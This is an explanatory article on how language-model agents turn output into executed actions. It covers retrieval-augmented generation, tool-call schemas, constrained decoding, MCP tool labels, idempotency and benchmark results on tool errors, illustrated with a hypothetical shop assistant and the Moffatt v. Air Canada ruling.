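# Acting on language-model output: tool use, retrieval-augmented generation and the reliability needed before automatic action

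## Language models that answer and language models that act

A language model is a program that continues a text one short piece at a time by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. What it learns about the world is stored in its numerical parameters and stays fixed when training ends. Companies first used language models to answer questions from customers and staff. Many now also let them open support tickets, issue refunds and change records, so they have to decide how likely a proposed action must be to be right before it runs without human review.

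A model on its own has no information about a particular shop's returns policy or an order placed yesterday. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies that information. A search component finds relevant passages in the shop's documents, software adds them to the model's input along with the question, and the model uses them to write its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, calls this the default way of adapting a model to knowledge that its parameters do not hold.

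A tool is a program function that a language model can request, such as a search, a calculation or a refund. The model only writes text, so to use a tool it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software, called the executor, then runs or refuses the call. OpenAI's current *Function calling* documentation divides the work the same way, with the model passing data to the application and the application's code fetching information or taking the action the model suggested.

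An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses a tool call, receives the result and chooses again. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the code around the model that builds its prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of the task. The executor is part of the harness.

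A read action uses a tool only to fetch information, such as the date of an order. A write action uses a tool to change something outside the model, for example by sending an email or moving money. Read actions can also do damage, since a lookup may expose private data. An automatic action is a write action that runs without a person approving that particular action.

### From retrieval to agents

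The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They set out to repair known weaknesses of models that work from their parameters alone: developers cannot easily update what such a model has learned, readers cannot see where an answer came from, and the model sometimes invents facts, which the field calls hallucination. Their system cut a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into lists of numbers, scored the passages by how well their numbers matched the question's, and handed the best five or ten to a text generator. In the simpler of two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was

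p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the retrieved passages z.

The first factor is the retriever's estimate of how likely passage z is to be the relevant one. The second is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given that passage. An answer therefore scores well when the passages the retriever rates highly also make that answer likely.

On Natural Questions, a test set of real search queries, the RAG system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters that answered from memory scored 34.5%, although the RAG system's generator had only 400 million. Lewis and colleagues also showed that they could update the system's knowledge by replacing the document collection, without retraining. When none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, the system still produced it in 11.8% of cases. The generator was combining clues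 in the passages with knowledge stored in its parameters. In later systems built on this design, too, an answer presented as coming from the documents may come partly from the model's parameters, and its wording need not show which part.

All of this was text for a person to read. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let a model search while it wrote. It prompted PaLM, a large Google model, with a few worked examples. The model wrote a "thought" in plain language and then an action, software ran the action and returned an observation, and the cycle repeated. The paper expands the model's set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action in L and by definition changes nothing outside the model. For factual questions, the other actions were searching for a Wikipedia entry, finding a phrase on the page and finishing with an answer.

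Yao and colleagues then read samples of failed attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning made up 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. But with search, faulty reasoning rose from 16% of the failures to 47%, partly because the model got stuck repeating the same steps, and useless search results accounted for another 23%.

The same loop was also tested in WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real product listings, where the model had to find and buy an item that met a written request. It succeeded in 40.0% of cases, against 59.6% for human experts. These scores date from 2022 and are useful only as history. The paper's ethics statement has aged better. It warned that a model connected to an outside environment might take harmful actions there, and pointed out that the test agents could not really buy anything or edit Wikipedia.

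Why the method worked is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its success on sequential tasks, such as a household text game, to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problem, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. This is a reason to be wary of treating a model's written "thoughts" as the cause of its correct actions, though use of the loop still spread.

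Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, built the use of tools into the model by training. Their model first inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text. Software ran every one of them, and a filter kept a call only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the text that follows when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call at all and with a call but no result, and τ is a margin that the researchers set. They kept a call if its result made the following text easier to predict by at least that margin. Further training on the filtered text then taught the model which tool to call, when to call it and with what arguments. The five tools were a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a calendar. All of them only retrieve or compute information, which matters because the method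 has to run each candidate call to find out whether it is useful. Running a calculator this way only takes computing time, but running a refund tool would pay out money for every bad guess.

Commercial interfaces soon offered both kinds of tool together. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* announced models trained to detect when a request called for a function and to write the call. In its examples, a question about the weather in Boston became a call to a weather lookup, and a request to ask Anya for coffee became a call to a function that sends email. The model's output is much the same in both cases, a function name and a few arguments. OpenAI distinguished between them elsewhere in the announcement, advising developers to ask users for confirmation before actions with real-world impact, such as sending an email or making a purchase. In *Function calling*, the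 software developer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively the ReAct pattern, carried out by models specially trained for it.

Retrieval then became one tool among several, a design called agentic RAG. *Fishing for Answers* (2025) describes a move from fixed pipelines to systems in which the model determines when and how to use outside tools, and *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists the use of multiple tools among the key features of agentic RAG. Tang and colleagues give the most useful definition, which depends on who decides the order of the steps. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order in advance, even if the pipeline searches several times, whereas in an agent the model chooses while it runs whether to search, what to search for, and when to stop. They add that a fixed workflow may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

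A developer who already has such a loop can give it a refund function by adding one entry to the list of tools. Tang and colleagues list what an agent is allowed to change as one of four open questions for the field.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey of how businesses use AI, found that companies are already spreading AI across more of their departments, with tools ranging from chatbots and coding agents to agentic systems that can act on their own across whole workflows. The finding relies on respondents' own reports and does not show how many companies let an agent carry out write actions without approval.

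### One mistaken belief, as an answer and as three actions

A hypothetical online shop has a support assistant that answers customers from the shop's policy documents and can look up their orders and memberships. The assistant also has three write tools, which let it open a ticket for the staff, refund $200, or delete a customer's account.

The shop sells a yearly membership for $200. Five months into her year, a member writes that she hardly uses it and would like to cancel. Under the current policy, cancelling only stops the next renewal. She keeps the membership until the year is out, gets no money back, and keeps her account. The search component, however, returns a policy that the shop withdrew two years ago, from a time when membership and account were one and the same. Under the old rule, cancelling closed the account and the shop paid back the fee. The model takes the old rule for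 the current one. ("Belief" is shorthand here for a false statement that shapes what the model writes next.)

Suppose first that the assistant can only answer. It writes that cancelling will close her account and that she will get her $200 back. This is wrong, but her card, membership and account have not changed yet. She may remember the terms differently, ask again, or look at the membership page.

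If the assistant also has the ticket tool, it opens a ticket to have the accounts team close the account and refund $200. This is a write action because it adds an entry to the staff's queue. Somebody still has to read the entry, and an employee who knows the current policy will probably stop the request, but one in a hurry may assume that the assistant has already checked.

With the refund tool, the assistant requests a $200 refund to the member's card. The customer and the payment exist and the amount matches, so the executor runs the call. The shop has paid out money it did not owe and the member never asked for. If someone notices, the shop can try to get the money back.

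The assistant uses the third tool to delete the account, along with her order history, saved addresses and the receipts she would need for a guarantee claim. If the shop keeps no copy, the deletion is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it with reasonable effort or expense.

The search result and the misreading are the same in all four cases, and the model is equally likely to have the policy wrong. A test of how often the assistant states the policy correctly would give all four the same score.

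### What changes when software executes the output

A reader can reject an answer. The member is a check on the assistant, even if nobody designed her as one, because she knows what she asked for and has some idea of what she signed up to. When the output goes to an executor instead, that check is lost unless someone builds a replacement. An executor can easily verify that an amount is a number and that a customer exists, but it can't tell from a well-formed call whether the policy behind it is still in force.

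The effect of an action may also outlast the conversation. The assistant can correct a wrong answer in its next message, but recovering the $200 takes another action by someone who has found out about the first one. The member has no particular reason to complain about money she received.

Other systems treat the result as fact. The refund enters the shop's accounts, and a nightly job may detect the repaid membership and switch off the member's benefits. The agent's later steps also build on it. In the set-up that Yao and colleagues formalised, the model chooses each step from a context that contains all its earlier actions and observations. After the refund, that context includes a success message, and the customer record shows a repaid fee. To the model at the next step, or to a colleague who opens the record a week later, this looks like evidence that the fee was due for repayment, and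 closing the account seems the natural next step.

Answers can still cause harm. Van Duijn and colleagues remark at the start of their textbook that language models' answers already influence people's decisions and actions, before any model acts directly. The member who reads that she will get $200 back may spend it. If the assistant tells her she has to delete her account to cancel, and she deletes it, she loses her order history just as she would if the executor had deleted it. An employee who pastes the assistant's answers into customer records without reading them does by hand what an executor would do automatically.

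Answering and acting therefore differ in degree. The difference depends on how likely someone with the right knowledge is to look at the output before it takes effect, and on how hard the effect is to reverse. By that measure, some write actions are less serious than some answers. A mistaken ticket that an employee closes within a minute does less damage than a mistaken answer about a guarantee that leads a customer to throw away a broken machine.

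## How a model's output becomes an executed action

When the member writes to cancel, the assistant follows the same steps whether it opens a ticket, refunds $200 or deletes her account. The ticket is the easiest case to trace.

### What the model reads before it chooses

Before each step, the harness assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines its arguments, their types and which are required. The schema for `open_ticket` might specify a customer number made up of a C and five digits, a category from a fixed list, a summary of up to 200 characters, and a priority of low, normal or high.

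The model has no access to the program behind a tool, so it relies heavily on the tool's description. In LangChain, a common framework for building agents, the comment that a programmer writes at the top of a function becomes this description, which the model uses when choosing a tool, as van Duijn and colleagues explain. If the shop's description of `open_ticket` reads only "creates a ticket for the accounts team", the model lacks the information that the accounts team tends to carry out tickets without checking them.

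The model also needs the cancellation policy. In this assistant the search is a tool, so the first call is a read action with a query such as "cancel yearly membership". Software has already cut the shop's documents into short chunks and indexed each one in two ways. A word index finds exact matches, such as a product code. The other index uses lists of numbers, as the original RAG system did, so a question about "stopping my subscription" can find a page on cancelling. When the query arrives, the software collects a broad set of candidates (200 in the textbook's sample code), and a slower, more accurate model reorders them. The software then sends the best eight to the language model, along with details such as their source and date. Van Duijn and colleagues recommend preferring recent sources at this stage. The shop's software does not do this, and the policy that the shop withdrew two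 years ago is now in the model's context like any other text.

### The structured call

The model now continues the text. It can continue with a reply to the member or with a tool call, and if it goes for the ticket it writes something like this:

```json
{
  "name": "open_ticket",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_id": "C20418",
    "category": "membership",
    "summary": "Cancel membership. Close account and refund $200.",
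    "priority": "normal"
  }
}
```

| Field | Where the value comes from | What software can check from the form alone |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | The list of tools in the model's input | A tool of this name exists |
| `customer_id` | The result of an earlier account lookup | It is a C followed by five digits |
| `category` | The schema's fixed list, from which the model picked the closest match | It is on the list |
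| `summary` | The member's message and the withdrawn policy, in the model's words | It is text of at most 200 characters |
| `priority` | The model's guess, since the member said nothing about urgency | It is low, normal or high |

Only the customer number is copied from the shop's database. The wish to cancel comes from the member, and the account closure and refund come from the withdrawn policy, but an employee who reads the summary sees a single request.

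The harness then parses the call, turning the text into data a program can use. It looks up the tool by name and checks the arguments against the schema. The harness stops the call if a bracket is missing, the model has made up the tool name, or an argument has a value the schema doesn't allow, such as a priority of "urgent".

In some agents, the model that plans the task leaves writing the tool call to a separate module, which may be another language model, and receives a summary of what happened. According to Van Duijn and colleagues, the advantage is that the planning model can keep an overview of the task. However, details can also be lost in the summary.

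### Constrained decoding

Many systems prevent malformed calls instead of rejecting them afterwards. The technique is called constrained decoding, and it works on the model's choice of each token, the short piece of text that a model produces at one step. Ordinarily the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one on that basis. With constrained decoding, the software first works out from the schema which tokens could still lead to a valid call. It rules out all the others and rescales the rest:

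p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) if token t is permitted, and p′(t) = 0 if it is not,

where the sum runs over all permitted tokens u.

Suppose the model has reached the priority field and, taking each word as one token, gives "urgent" a probability of 0.90, "high" 0.06, "normal" 0.03 and "low" 0.01. The schema doesn't allow "urgent", so the software drops it and divides the other three by 0.10, which makes them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The call will pass validation unless the model hits its length limit before completing it. But if the software draws at random from these probabilities, there is a 40% chance that the request goes into the queue as normal or low, even though the model gave "urgent" a probability of 0.90.

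A required field can do more harm. If the schema requires a customer number and the model has not looked one up, the model cannot write "unknown" and must still produce a C and five digits, which may be another customer's number. Developers can allow an empty value in such a field, or have the harness fill in the number from the member's login so that the model never writes it.

A call can be wrong even when the schema has not forced any of its content. The ticket above, for example, is wrong even though its syntax is correct. Adding a field for whether the policy is still in force would not solve this, because the model would have to fill in that value too and could get it wrong.

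### Execution and the next step

The executor enters the ticket in the shop's system and returns a result such as "Ticket 7731 created", which the harness adds to the context before it runs the model again. The model has no memory of its own between steps, so this line is its only record of the ticket. On a long task the context fills up, so Van Duijn and colleagues recommend that the harness summarise earlier results from time to time and keep a running note of the plan and important findings. If the summary leaves out the ticket, the model may well create a duplicate.

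Errors come back to the model in the same way. The model can then correct the arguments and repeat the call, try another tool or tell the customer that something went wrong. This works well when the error message describes the fault, such as a delivery date in the past. Reporting only that a customer number does not exist is riskier, because the model can keep trying numbers until the executor accepts one, which may belong to a different customer.

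### The Model Context Protocol and its labels

A shop that wants to connect its assistant to a ticket system, a payment provider and a customer database can write separate code for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced by the AI company Anthropic in 2024, offers a common format instead. An MCP server provides tools, and a client inside the assistant fetches the list of tools and sends calls to the server. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software libraries close to half a billion times a month, according to its release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

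The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines standard messages for the cycle described above. The client requests the list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and schemas. To call a tool, it sends the tool's name and arguments. The server must validate all inputs. If the tool does not exist or the request is malformed, the server returns a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. If a value is out of range or a business rule forbids the action, the server returns an ordinary result marked as an error, and the client should pass this result to the model so the model can adjust the call.

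The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. An assistant that issues refunds automatically can therefore still comply with the protocol.

A tool definition can carry four labels that describe the tool's behaviour:

| Label | Question it answers | What a client should assume if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool only read, without changing anything? | No |
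| `destructiveHint` | If it makes changes, can it destroy something as well as add to it? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to call again with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or outside content? | Yes |

Clients mostly use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, according to a March post on the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client may run a read-only tool without asking and show a warning before running a destructive one.

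The server's developer writes the labels, and the protocol does not verify them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Clients must therefore treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides which servers to trust. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that in practice most clients trust a server simply because the user has installed it.

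The shop runs its own server and has no reason to mislabel its tools, but even honest labels can mislead because they describe the kind of change a tool makes, not what it costs. Deleting an account is plainly destructive, but a refund only adds an entry to the payment records, so a careful developer could label it non-destructive. A client that only warns about destructive tools would then pay out $200 without a warning.

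Many servers also ship without labels, and some clients do not follow the cautious defaults. Developers from several companies are working on changes, and Model Context Protocol lists six open proposals. For now, it recommends using labels to inform users and relying on software-enforced controls, such as restrictions on network access, for safety guarantees. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) also makes implementers responsible for providing secure default behaviour through careful coding and validation.

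### Deciding whether to call a tool at all

The first few tokens the assistant writes determine whether it replies to the member or calls a tool. It predicts these tokens the same way it predicts any others. The shop's instructions and training on examples of tool use influence the prediction, but an ordinary agent has no separate component that checks whether a call is necessary.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool to test how well models make this choice. Its 18 simulated environments fall into three groups, which test calculation, factual knowledge and the ability to follow a procedure step by step, such as tracing what code will print. The tasks in each environment range from easy to hard. An easy one asks for 20 + 20 or the capital of France. A hard one asks for the product of two enormous numbers, or for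 the year of a treaty that the researchers invented, so that the model can only get it from the tool. Three of the environments require chains of three calls, each dependent on the one before. The researchers ran six open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,700 test tasks.

Without any instruction on when to use tools, the models made between 2,100 and 4,400 tool calls on the 2,250 tasks outside the chained environments. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task, although it could have answered most of them directly.

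Telling models that tools are expensive and should be used sparingly reduced the number of calls, even on hard tasks, where the models needed them. For every call per task that the instruction eliminated, the accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 points on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B lost almost no accuracy, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

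Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool gave mixed results. The Qwen3 models made fewer unnecessary calls on easy tasks. The two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller Llama model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger.

Sun and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether a model would fail a task without tools. The probe's input was the model's hidden state, the numbers the model has computed after reading the task and before writing anything. After training on 900 tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 on the 2,250 test tasks, depending on the model. This means that, given a random task that needed a tool and a random task that did not, the probe gives the one that needed it a higher score in 89 to 96% of cases.

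The probe still reached 0.83 to 0.91 on the medium tasks alone, where the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. This suggests that it was not just telling very large numbers from small ones. The paper's title goes further than this evidence, which shows that a trained classifier can read the information off the model's internal state, but not that the model knows when it needs a tool.

The researchers also used the probe's prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's response, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. The model then wrote the rest. Averaged over the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The best of the other methods with a similar loss of accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, and the researchers had to force the format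 of the response to get the full effect.

These results apply better to the shop's lookups than to its refunds. The tools in When2Tool only compute or retrieve, so an unnecessary call adds a small fee and a short delay. In the probe's training data, a tool is also labeled necessary if the model cannot complete the task without it. No model can pay a refund without a refund tool, so that definition would make the tool necessary for every refund, even one the shop doesn't owe. If models overuse write tools in the same way, the shop will have unnecessary tickets and payments, but When2Tool cannot be used to test this because it has no write tools.

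### When an action succeeds and the agent sees an error

Suppose another customer has returned a coffee machine and the shop does owe him $200. The assistant requests the refund and the payment provider pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. After thirty seconds the executor reports a timeout. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never reached the provider. If it tries again, the customer gets $400. Retrying `open_ticket` in the same situation gives the staff two tickets for the same problem, and a different employee may act on each.

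Early work on tool use, such as ReAct and Toolformer, took the tool's response as an accurate report of what had happened. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, set out when this holds. They call a tool atomic if

r ≡ (S → S′),

where S is the true state of the world before the call, S′ is the state after it, and r is the response that the agent receives. In an atomic tool, the response faithfully reports the change. Real tools break this rule in several ways. Besides the timeout after a successful action, a database may go on showing the old state for a while because one of its copies has not caught up. A service may carry out only part of an action and still report success. And a call may fail because someone has changed the record since the agent last read it.

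One remedy is an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but paying someone $200 is not. The key is a unique code that the caller attaches to an action and sends again with every retry. If the payment provider has already processed a payment with that key, it does not pay again.

For this to work, the provider has to support such keys and the retry has to carry the same one. Mansoor and colleagues compute theirs from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and the time, rounded to an interval. The key therefore changes if the model words the ticket's summary slightly differently on its second attempt, or if the retry falls into the next interval, and the provider then treats the retry as a new action. Conversely, two genuine refunds with identical arguments in the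 same interval share a key, so the provider would ignore the second. It is safer for the harness to create a key once, when the model first proposes the action, and reuse it for every retry.

MCP itself does not prevent duplicates. Since the July 2026 version, a server can pause a call to ask for a confirmation or a missing detail. The client then resends the call with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* points out that this is itself a retry, and quotes the NSA's guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". The request ID cannot serve as an idempotency key, because MCP requires a different one for the second attempt. The server may give the client a piece of data to send back with the answer, and a refund tool could use it to recognise a call it has already started, but the tool's developer has to build this in.

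The other remedy is to check whether the action has already succeeded before retrying it. After the timeout, the executor queries the payment provider for the refund. This is a read action, so it is safe to repeat. The check must cover everything the action was meant to achieve, which here means that a $200 refund for the right payment has gone through. If the executor only checks that a refund record exists, it will treat a half-finished refund as complete.

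Mansoor and colleagues give the check three possible outcomes. If the action has taken effect, the software reports success and does not retry. If it has not, the software sends the call again with the same key. If the state is unclear, the software waits and checks again, up to a fixed number of times. A check that comes too early may miss a refund that the provider has already paid, and then only the key prevents a second payment.

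They tested this in a simulation with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model. In one task the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and in the other it had to record an invoice. The simulation injected faults at three levels. At the highest, the probability of a timeout after dispatch was 35%. One version of the agent retried immediately after an error, while the other used checks and idempotency keys. Each version ran 25 times on each task at each fault level, for a total of 300 runs, and both faced the same sequence of faults.

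| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, immediate retry | Runs with duplicates, check first | Success, immediate retry | Success, check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
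| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Duplicates fell in all six settings. The paper calls the reduction statistically significant in every one, but its p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels are above 0.05 (0.0502 and 0.0622). This is not surprising with only 25 runs per version.

With checks, the agent succeeded in 100% of the customer runs at the high fault level, even though a fifth of those runs contained duplicate messages and the task called for exactly one. This is probably because the formal condition for success covers the customer's status and activation date but does not count messages. For a shop that pays refunds, the duplicates matter more than the success rate. The agent without checks had been instructed to retry without looking at the true state and to leave out idempotency keys. The comparison therefore measures the damage from blind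 retries, but does not show how often an agent would retry blindly without being told to.

In a separate run of the customer task at the medium fault level, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that checked after an error but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs and produced duplicates in 20%. The full method succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in 28%, compared with 58% and 42% for immediate retry. Most of the benefit thus came from the check, and the additional retry may even have done harm, since the simulation could inject another fault. The difference between the two versions with checks is small and comes from a single setting, so it could be due to chance. Still, for a refund, the result supports checking once and then passing an unresolved case to an employee, since a late refund is easier to correct than a double one.

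## How errors in documents and answers become wrong actions

Idempotency keys and status checks stop a shop from carrying out one action twice, but they do not prevent an action that is wrong to begin with. An error at any point between the search and the action's effect can lead to a wrong action, even if nobody planted misleading text for the model to read.

### Seven places where an error can enter

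The error with the withdrawn membership policy occurs in retrieval. The old and new policies use almost the same words about cancelling a membership, so the old one can easily rank first in a search. Marking it as withdrawn helps only if the search software uses the mark.

The model can also misread the right document. Suppose the current policy allows a refund of the membership fee only if a member cancels within 14 days and has not used any benefits. The assistant treats either condition as enough and refunds $200 to a member who is five months into her year but has never used a benefit.

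An assistant can apply a correct rule to the wrong customer. For example, Daniel Weber has returned a $200 coffee machine and is owed a refund. The account lookup finds two customers with that name who both bought the machine. The assistant refunds the one who kept his, and the call passes all the executor's checks.

An assistant is especially likely to choose the wrong tool when no tool fits. A customer asks the shop to take her off its mailing list. The assistant has no tool for this and should open a ticket for the staff. Instead it deletes her account, because the account-deletion tool's description, "removes a customer's data", is closest to her wording.

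Sometimes the model invents an argument. The refund tool might require the date a returned item reached the warehouse, and if the customer hasn't mentioned one, the assistant might fill in yesterday's. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2024 test in which models given incomplete requests tended to make up plausible values instead of asking. The review also reports the term "functional hallucination" for the wider problem of well-formed actions with the wrong content, as opposed to false statements.

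The assistant may skip a step that must come first. The shop's rules require a check for open orders before anyone deletes an account. A customer asks for deletion, the assistant goes straight to the delete tool, and a parcel in transit is no longer linked to any customer record. The benchmark *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) has a separate class for write calls made before a required lookup. Its classifier puts each failed run into the first class that fits, and it checks the order of calls before their values. If an agent skips the lookup and also deletes the wrong customer's account, the run counts only as an ordering error, so the benchmark will tend to undercount cases where the agent acts on the wrong customer.

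Finally, a tool may have effects that its description leaves out. Suppose a customer has opened two accounts by mistake and wants to delete the empty one. The assistant passes the right customer number, but the tool deletes every account registered to the same email address, including the one with her order history. The description didn't mention this, so the model's choice was correct given everything it had read.

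### How often models get tools and arguments wrong

Benchmarks that count tool errors usually mix those a harness would stop with those it would run. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) breaks down the errors of mostly small open models. For Phi-4, one of these models, 45% of the argument errors were wrong values, 29% were missing arguments and 26% were superfluous ones. Of its tool-selection errors, 69% were necessary tools left out, 20% were extra tools called and 11% were made-up tools. Because these are shares of the errors, a shop cannot use them to predict how many calls will go wrong, but they do help it judge the damage. The harness rejects a call if the tool does not exist or a required argument is missing, but it runs calls with wrong values in the right format and unnecessary calls, such as a refund that was not needed.

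Harmless errors can be very frequent. At one difficulty level in *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 made an average of 8.7 calls per task that lacked a required argument, and MiniMax-M2 made 13.4 at a harder level. The test server refused these calls, so they mainly wasted time. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) found that, for most models, more tool-call errors were associated with lower task success. It attributes this to models misunderstanding the tools, but hard tasks could also cause both the errors and the failures.

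The most useful figures for a support assistant come from *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, in which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 57 models on 256 conversations modelled on real user logs. Each conversation contains four tasks, and users often leave out details they mentioned earlier. Some tasks need one tool call or several. In others, the user is only chatting, or the assistant should ask for missing information.

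| Model | One call needed | Several calls needed | Question to the user needed | No tool needed | All four tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 56.6% | 40.2% | 52.3% | 94.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.2% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 80.5% | 12.5% |
| Grok-4 | 59.4% | 41.4% | 33.6% | 66.0% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 | 46.1% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 84.4% | 5.9% |

No model got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations. One mistake fails the whole conversation, so this measure makes the models look less reliable than they are on single tasks. Gemini 2.0 Thinking completed 61% of the individual tasks, and 0.61 to the fourth power is about 0.14. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

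The column on questions is the most relevant to invented arguments. GPT-5 handled fewer than a third of these tasks correctly. Whenever the model calls a write tool instead of asking, it has to fill in the missing detail itself, though a failure on these tasks does not necessarily mean that it made up a value.

The models in the table did best when no tool was needed. *From Text to Voice* (2026), which tested voice assistants, found that most models were less reliable in such cases. GPT-Realtime-1.5 was right in 73.1% of cases that needed no tool, against 85.2% of those that required a call. The results may not conflict, since the tool-free tasks of Yu and colleagues are conversational and probably easy to recognise. The mailing-list request is harder, because it sounds like an order to delete something.

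### Why a grounded answer can justify a wrong action

Groundedness is the degree to which the documents a model received support its answer. One simple way to measure it is to split the answer into separate statements and check each against the documents:

groundedness = supported statements / all statements.

The assistant's answer about the membership says that cancelling closes the account and that the shop repays $200. The withdrawn policy supports both statements, so the answer scores 2/2, but both actions based on it are wrong.

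A groundedness check compares the assistant's answer with its source text, but whether an action is right also depends on who the customer is, what has happened to the order, today's date and what the tool actually does. The check could catch the misread 14-day exception. It would miss the mix-up between the two Daniel Webers, because the assistant states the refund rule correctly, and it would miss the invented warehouse date, which appears only in the tool call. A developer could extend the check to the tool call and require every argument to appear in the customer's message or in a lookup result. That would stop the invented date but not the $200 refund to the wrong Weber, whose customer number did come from a lookup.

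An ungrounded answer can still be correct. The original RAG system, for example, answered some questions correctly from memory. A shop that measured only its assistant's rate of ungrounded answers would count some correct answers as failures and miss every action based on an outdated policy.

Checking what the agent has changed is more informative. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank whose support agent has to find the rules in 698 documents and then act on customers' accounts. On average, a task requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. The agent succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate on the 97 tasks, at 25.5%.

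The researchers then removed the retrieval step by putting exactly the documents each task needed into the model's context. The best result rose only to 39.7%, by Claude 4.5 Opus. Even with the right documents, it left the accounts in the wrong state in about three out of five cases. Not all of these failures were misreadings, since an agent can also mishandle the conversation or make its calls in the wrong order. The two best results also come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure exactly how much bad retrieval lowers the score.

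One of the tasks shows how a sensible answer leads to a wrong action. A customer who has lost a wallet containing bank cards asks the agent to freeze a card. An agent that finds the instructions for freezing a card can describe them accurately and follow them. But freezing this card is a mistake, even though the instructions and the customer's account are correct, because the card's rules and recent transactions together require the agent to cancel it.

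Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. But the test is easier than work at a real business in one way, because Shi and colleagues took care to keep their documents consistent with one another. An agent in *τ-Knowledge* is therefore unlikely to find a policy that the bank has already withdrawn.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

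The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The central facts are well documented, since Moffatt had a screenshot of the reply and an airline representative had admitted that it contained "misleading words". The amount is less certain because it depends on a reduced fare of about $380 per flight, which Moffatt said an employee had quoted on the phone. The tribunal accepted the figure because Air Canada offered no other.

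Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. He saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: 650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

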